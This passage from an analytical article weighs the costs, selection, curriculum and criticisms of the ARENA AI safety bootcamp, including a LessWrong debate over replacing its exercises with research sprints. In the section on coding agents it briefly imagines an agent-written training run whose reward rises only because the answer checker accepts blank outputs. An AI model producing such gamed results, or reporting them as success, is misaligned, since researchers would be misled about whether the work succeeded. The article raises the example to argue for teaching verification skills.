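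Open Philanthropy later gave ARENA a larger grant of £817,200. Spread over the 84 people in 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, this comes to about £9,730 each. This assumes the grant covered those three cohorts. The best evidence for that is ARENA's 7.0 report, which calls 7.0 arguably the most successful cohort of its "2025 grant period". If the grant covered only 5.0 and 6.0, the figure rises to about £14,860 per person. If it also covered 8.0, the figure falls to about £7,430, almost the same as for 4.0.

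Some of the apparent increase since 4.0 probably went on housing, because ARENA raised its accommodation budget for 5.0 and paid slightly more again to house the 7.0 cohort together. The grant may also have supported work for people who never came to London, such as the new website for ARENA's teaching materials, in which case the bootcamp itself cost less. But these sums exclude any money from other sources and the five weeks of earnings that some participants gave up.

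Whether £9,730 per participant is good value depends mostly on how many people enter the field only because of ARENA. Each additional person would cost about £29,000 if that were true of one participant in three, and about £97,000 if it were true of one in ten. ARENA's published figures are compatible with either.

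## Is ARENA training people in what the field lacks?

A training programme is most useful when employers can't find enough people with the skills it teaches. ARENA rejects around nine in ten applicants, so plenty of people want its training, but it is harder to tell whether safety organisations are short of people who have completed it. In January 2026, a former participant and TA argued on LessWrong that ARENA's exercises don't teach the skills that are scarce, and that participants should spend their time on research projects instead.

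### Applications and places

| Cohort | Applications | Selected | Completed | Had or were pursuing a PhD | Already in AI safety | At least a year as a software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | about 350 | 33 | 28 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| ARENA 6.0 | about 280 | 31 | 27 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| ARENA 7.0 | about 370 | 34 | 29 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 571 | 35 | 26 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Applications doubled between 6.0 and 8.0, while the number of places stayed at about 30. ARENA selected 11% of applicants for 6.0 and 6% for 8.0. ARENA also mentions 30 offers for 8.0, but the right figure is probably 35, because 27 people started and eight others who were selected could not come. Four of the 29 people in 7.0 had impressed ARENA in earlier rounds but could not attend then.

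These numbers show how many people want a place, not how many the field needs. ARENA doesn't report how many of the people it rejected could have kept up with the course. Its 7.0 report describes the job market in technical AI safety as "highly competitive" but doesn't say why. The field may already have more trained people than it can employ, in which case a larger ARENA would mostly produce more disappointed applicants. Or employers may have money for new posts but find most candidates too weak, in which case the field needs better training.

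### PhDs and people already in the field

ARENA calls 8.0 its most academically senior cohort and says earlier ones leaned towards mid-career software engineers. That is true of 7.0, but 5.0 looked much like 8.0, so the mix has gone back and forth. ARENA 6.0 admitted four undergraduates, and its participants were aged 18 to 53.

It isn't clear how much of this ARENA intends. In its report after 5.0, ARENA wrote that the larger number of PhDs was not a deliberate choice, but later explained that it had selected more experienced people because they could contribute to AI safety very soon.

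Someone who already works in AI safety doesn't need ARENA's help to enter the field, so the course is useful to them only if it makes them better at their work. Hindmarch, who comments on LessWrong as JamesH, once advised that a person already strong in mechanistic interpretability could probably find better ways to improve at it than ARENA. He thought they might still benefit from the weeks on reinforcement learning and evals, or from a capstone project with advisers.

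The academics in 8.0 are a different case because many came from other fields, including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. They had research experience but often little machine learning experience. Before the course, the cohort rated its PyTorch skills at 4.3 out of 10, compared with about 5 in each of the previous three cohorts. A few weeks of guided coding may give a particle physicist who wants to work on AI safety exactly the skills they lack.

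### Keeping the material current

Every report since 5.0 has included a warning that AI safety methods can become obsolete within months. ARENA has long tried to choose its topics accordingly. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, interpretability exercises should cover areas of active research. That is one reason ARENA has no exercises on causal tracing, an influential method for finding which parts of a network produce a particular answer.

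ARENA can take a long time to add new material. After 5.0 ended in May 2025, it was considering a section on AI control, which it first taught in June 2026. It was also considering a course on technical governance, which does not appear among the additions in later reports. One reason may be that McDougall, Hindmarch and Quarel, who write the exercises, all have other work. In its 7.0 report, ARENA said it hoped to hire a full-time content developer during 2026.

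ARENA then added a lot of material at once. McDougall's chapter on alignment science alone has five sets of exercises, each meant to take one or two days. But the course is still five weeks long, so ARENA will eventually have to decide what to cut. Some participants in 8.0 were already getting through only half of the interpretability material.

One participant in 8.0 asked whether interpretability still deserved so much time, given the industry's changing priorities. But it is the most popular subject, named as the favourite part of the course by 15 of 29 people in 7.0 and nine of 26 in 8.0. ARENA's surveys are a good guide to what participants enjoy, but those who have not yet worked in the field may not know what they will need there.

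### Satellites or a bigger bootcamp

ARENA changed its approach to reaching more people after its 5.0 bootcamp, when it decided that its limited resources would do more good helping people studying alone and other groups teaching its material (which it called "ARENA clones" and later "satellites") than "chasing marginal gains" in London. Its plans included recorded lectures, walkthroughs of important exercises and guidebooks for other programmes' TAs. After 6.0, ARENA repeated the argument and added a plan to write material for a broader audience than the bootcamp's.

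The main result so far is a new website, announced in ARENA's 7.0 report, that brings all the exercises together. ARENA intends to add user accounts and progress trackers. After 8.0, however, ARENA wrote that it wanted to expand its in-person programmes in the near future. It gave no target, date or location, and its list of improvements no longer had a section on satellites and independent learners.

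ARENA's reason for expanding was that in-person programmes give people the structure and motivation to finish the material. This is a good argument against relying on a website, but it supports satellites as well. A university group that books a room for two weeks, puts people in pairs and finds a few TAs provides structure, and it may not have to house anyone in London. But it can't easily offer the contact with working researchers that people get at LISA. ARENA's choice between satellites and a bigger bootcamp therefore depends partly on how much of the benefit comes from that contact, which its surveys have not measured separately. The reports on 5.0 to 8.0 also don't include the number of satellites or the number of people who finish the course through them.

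### The proposal for research sprints

Lovkush Agarwal published *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* on 10 January 2026 under the username TheManxLoiner. According to their MATS staff profile, Agarwal has a PhD in pure mathematics, worked as a data scientist and then spent 2024 and 2025 on several AI safety programmes. Agarwal was a research manager at MATS when the proposal appeared and had been a TA on ARENA 6.0, where one participant specifically praised their one-to-one help.

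Agarwal thinks ARENA is valuable and deserves its reputation, but would replace most of the teaching with *research sprints*, short self-directed projects lasting about a week. Applicants would have to know ARENA's existing material already, and an automated quiz would test them on it. The programme would then have five parts:

- **Week 0 (optional):** research engineering, such as estimating how much computing power an experiment needs and using AI coding tools, along with project management and teamwork.
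- **Week 1:** an interpretability project.
- **Week 2:** an evals project.
- **Week 3:** a project on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.
- **Week 4:** a project of the participant's choice, or work on open-source software with the people who maintain it.

Fellows from programmes such as MATS could mentor the projects for a week at a time, which would also give the fellows practice at mentoring. Participants would have to share their work, so that other programmes could judge them on it rather than on their admission to ARENA.

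### Are research skills the scarce ones?

Agarwal's main argument is that ARENA's exercises differ from research because they are small and self-contained, and each has a correct answer that a prewritten test can check. A researcher has to decide what experiment to run, set it up and work out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Agarwal adds that ARENA leaves out much of the practical work of machine learning. For example, participants mostly use the training settings they are given and have no time to learn how to tune them or tell when the settings are causing a problem.

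The former participant who later completed MATS, posting as sturb, largely agreed. They thought most of the really valuable material would fit into one week, and that solving the exercises had done little to improve their research. They knew of many excellent interpretability researchers who had never done anything similar. In their view, the hardest parts of research are asking good questions, designing experiments and developing a sense of what is worth pursuing.

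This testimony is useful, but the researchers sturb mentions show only that people can succeed without ARENA's exercises, and they might have succeeded faster with them. The same applies to a figure from Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has spoken at several ARENA cohorts and mentors fellows at MATS. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda reported that five of the eight people in one group had minimal interpretability experience when they started but were doing very well. They also had months of close supervision, which few people can get.

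Agarwal supports the sprints by citing Nanda's advice to newcomers, which Agarwal describes as studying the relevant material first and then starting short projects. ARENA already follows that order, with several weeks of exercises and then a capstone. The disagreement is about how much time each part should get, and some participants leaned slightly towards Agarwal's view. People in 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 asked for longer capstone projects, and those in 8.0 liked having a hackathon as a second chance to do research. However, only three of 26 people in 8.0 chose the capstone as their favourite part of the course, down from eight of 28 in 5.0.

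Another commenter doubted that the sprints would work as described. The commenter expected most participants to be rusty in at least one subject and to spend part of each week revising. Organisers would need to give them specific projects of perhaps 20 to 30 hours, with clear goals, and provide TAs to help when the software broke. If that is right, the sprints would resemble ARENA's exercises more than Agarwal hopes.

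### Is ARENA mainly a signal?

Agarwal also argued that ARENA benefited the field most as a signal to other programmes, partly on the evidence that many participants had already done AI safety research. ARENA's figures support that description of participants for 5.0 and 8.0, but much less for 6.0 and 7.0, when only four of 56 people were safety researchers. Those figures may not include people who had done research alongside another job or a degree.

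The other evidence came from ARBOx, the two-week course in Oxford. At least four of its alumni had gone on to leading fellowships, and Agarwal wondered what ARENA's extra three weeks added. Hindmarch replied that this might simply show that a structured course makes people better applicants. Agarwal accepted that "signalling" might be the wrong word and restated the point, saying that ARENA, ARBOx and the fellowships all choose people in similar ways, so those four would probably have done well anyway.

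This second version, that ARENA is good at finding people who were going to succeed, is stronger because it doesn't require employers to be impressed by ARENA's name. But four people are too few to show this, and nobody in the discussion knew how those four would have done without ARBOx.

Another commenter pointed out that some people attend ARENA after MATS, when another credential would add little to their CV. Agarwal answered that doing so might even look bad, since employers could ask why a MATS fellow still needed the course. This supports the commenter's case more than Agarwal's, because someone who attends despite that risk presumably wants to learn something.

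An ARBOx organiser thought signalling was "at best incomplete" as an explanation. Participants gave an average score of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether the course had helped them develop technical skills, and much lower scores to statements about its value as a signal. People with more research experience did not seem to find the teaching less useful. These answers show that participants feel they learned something, but are weaker evidence about signalling because participants can't see how fellowships assess their applications.

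The organiser believed that much of ARBOx's value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which might not grow much with extra weeks. That would explain how a two-week course could have such good results. Agarwal recommends ARBOx over ARENA because it offers much of the benefit in 40% of the time. The organiser agreed that ARBOx was efficient, but thought most people who could spare five weeks would learn more by doing ARENA and then a few sprints.

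### Replace the exercises or add to them?

Hindmarch conceded that four weeks of sprints would probably be more effective than ARENA for people who already knew its material. But he thought such people would be hard to find, because most people struggle to get through the exercises alone. He also pointed out that many programmes already offer research experience, while relatively few teach the skills needed for it. So even if sprints are better in general, one more research programme could be worth less than the teaching it replaced.

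Hindmarch and Agarwal also had different people in mind. Hindmarch worried about making sprints accessible to people at an early stage. Agarwal thought ARENA's participants were further along, and that most could do a solid project before the course began. Each description fits some participants. A safety researcher in ARENA 5.0 might have learned more from four projects, while a software engineer in ARENA 7.0 might have been lost for the first two weeks.

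Of the commenters who took a side, only sturb wanted ARENA itself to change. Hindmarch thought week-long sprints were worth running separately, and the ARBOx organiser was excited by the idea of them as a next step after ARENA. Running them separately seems the better plan, at least at first, because organisers could compare people who did both with people who went straight from ARENA to a fellowship, without closing a course that participants value.

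The original post argued that ARENA could not scale because it relied on TAs, and contrasted its about 75 participants a year with more than 200 at MATS. Hindmarch replied that TAs were not the main obstacle to growth and that sprints would probably need more of them. Agarwal then dropped the argument and edited the post to say that scalability was not an important benefit. The comparison with MATS had given sprints little support anyway, because MATS depends on many mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows with 100 mentors, whereas ARENA 8.0 had four TAs for 26 people. Hindmarch did not say what the main obstacle was, and ARENA's later announcement that it wanted to grow doesn't explain it either.

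### Coding agents

AI coding agents may be a bigger threat to ARENA's exercises than any rival programme. Of the skills sturb listed as necessary for a researcher, they thought agents were most likely to take over writing code, which is the skill ARENA mainly teaches. Agarwal expected TAs to matter less as language models got better at explaining things. Participants in ARENA 8.0 seem to have noticed the change too, as agentic coding workflows were among the topics they most often asked ARENA to add.

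Writing a PPO agent by hand is less useful if a coding agent can do it in minutes, but the researcher still has to know whether the result is right. For example, a coding agent might write a training run in which the model's reward rises steadily, but only because the program that checks the answers accepts blank ones. Someone who has built a similar system might look at the checker first, while someone who hasn't might report that the training worked.

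This is a reason to keep teaching how these systems work, though not necessarily to have people write so much of the code themselves. ARENA could test this by giving agent-written experiments with hidden mistakes to past participants and to people who narrowly missed a place, then counting how many mistakes each group found.

Agents also make it more important to know how to use computing power well, because researchers who can set up experiments quickly will want to run more of them. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow describes leaving experiments running overnight before realising that 32 processors could do in 30 minutes what two did in eight hours. The total computing was the same, but the fellow could try another idea sooner. Agarwal's week 0 would cover decisions like this.

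### What employers need

Neither side in the discussion cited evidence from employers about which jobs they struggle to fill. The closest information comes from people trying to enter the field. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that its scholars saw fewer obstacles to a career in alignment than at the start. The obstacles that shrank most were a lack of mentorship, collaborators, experience with a particular research agenda and grant-writing skill. Many scholars still worried about their publication record, and funding had become a bigger concern.

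A five-week course can introduce people to collaborators, but it can't do much about publications or funding. That gives some support to Agarwal's view that research experience is harder to get. However, the survey is more than two years old, and these scholars had already passed a demanding selection process. People rejected for weak coding would have named different obstacles.

ARENA is well placed to collect better evidence because staff from Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and MATS have given careers talks to its participants. ARENA could ask these organizations and other employers which skills their rejected candidates most often lacked, and publish the answers alongside its surveys.

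### Reactions to the reports

The discussion of Agarwal's proposal is the most detailed public debate about ARENA. The post received 28 points from reader votes on LessWrong and 15 comments, six of them from Agarwal. ARENA's 4.0 report received 45 points but only three comments, according to a summary page for the report. There is little sign of debate about the later reports on LessWrong or the EA Forum. ARENA has invited readers to send suggestions through a private form, so it may have received criticism that isn't public.
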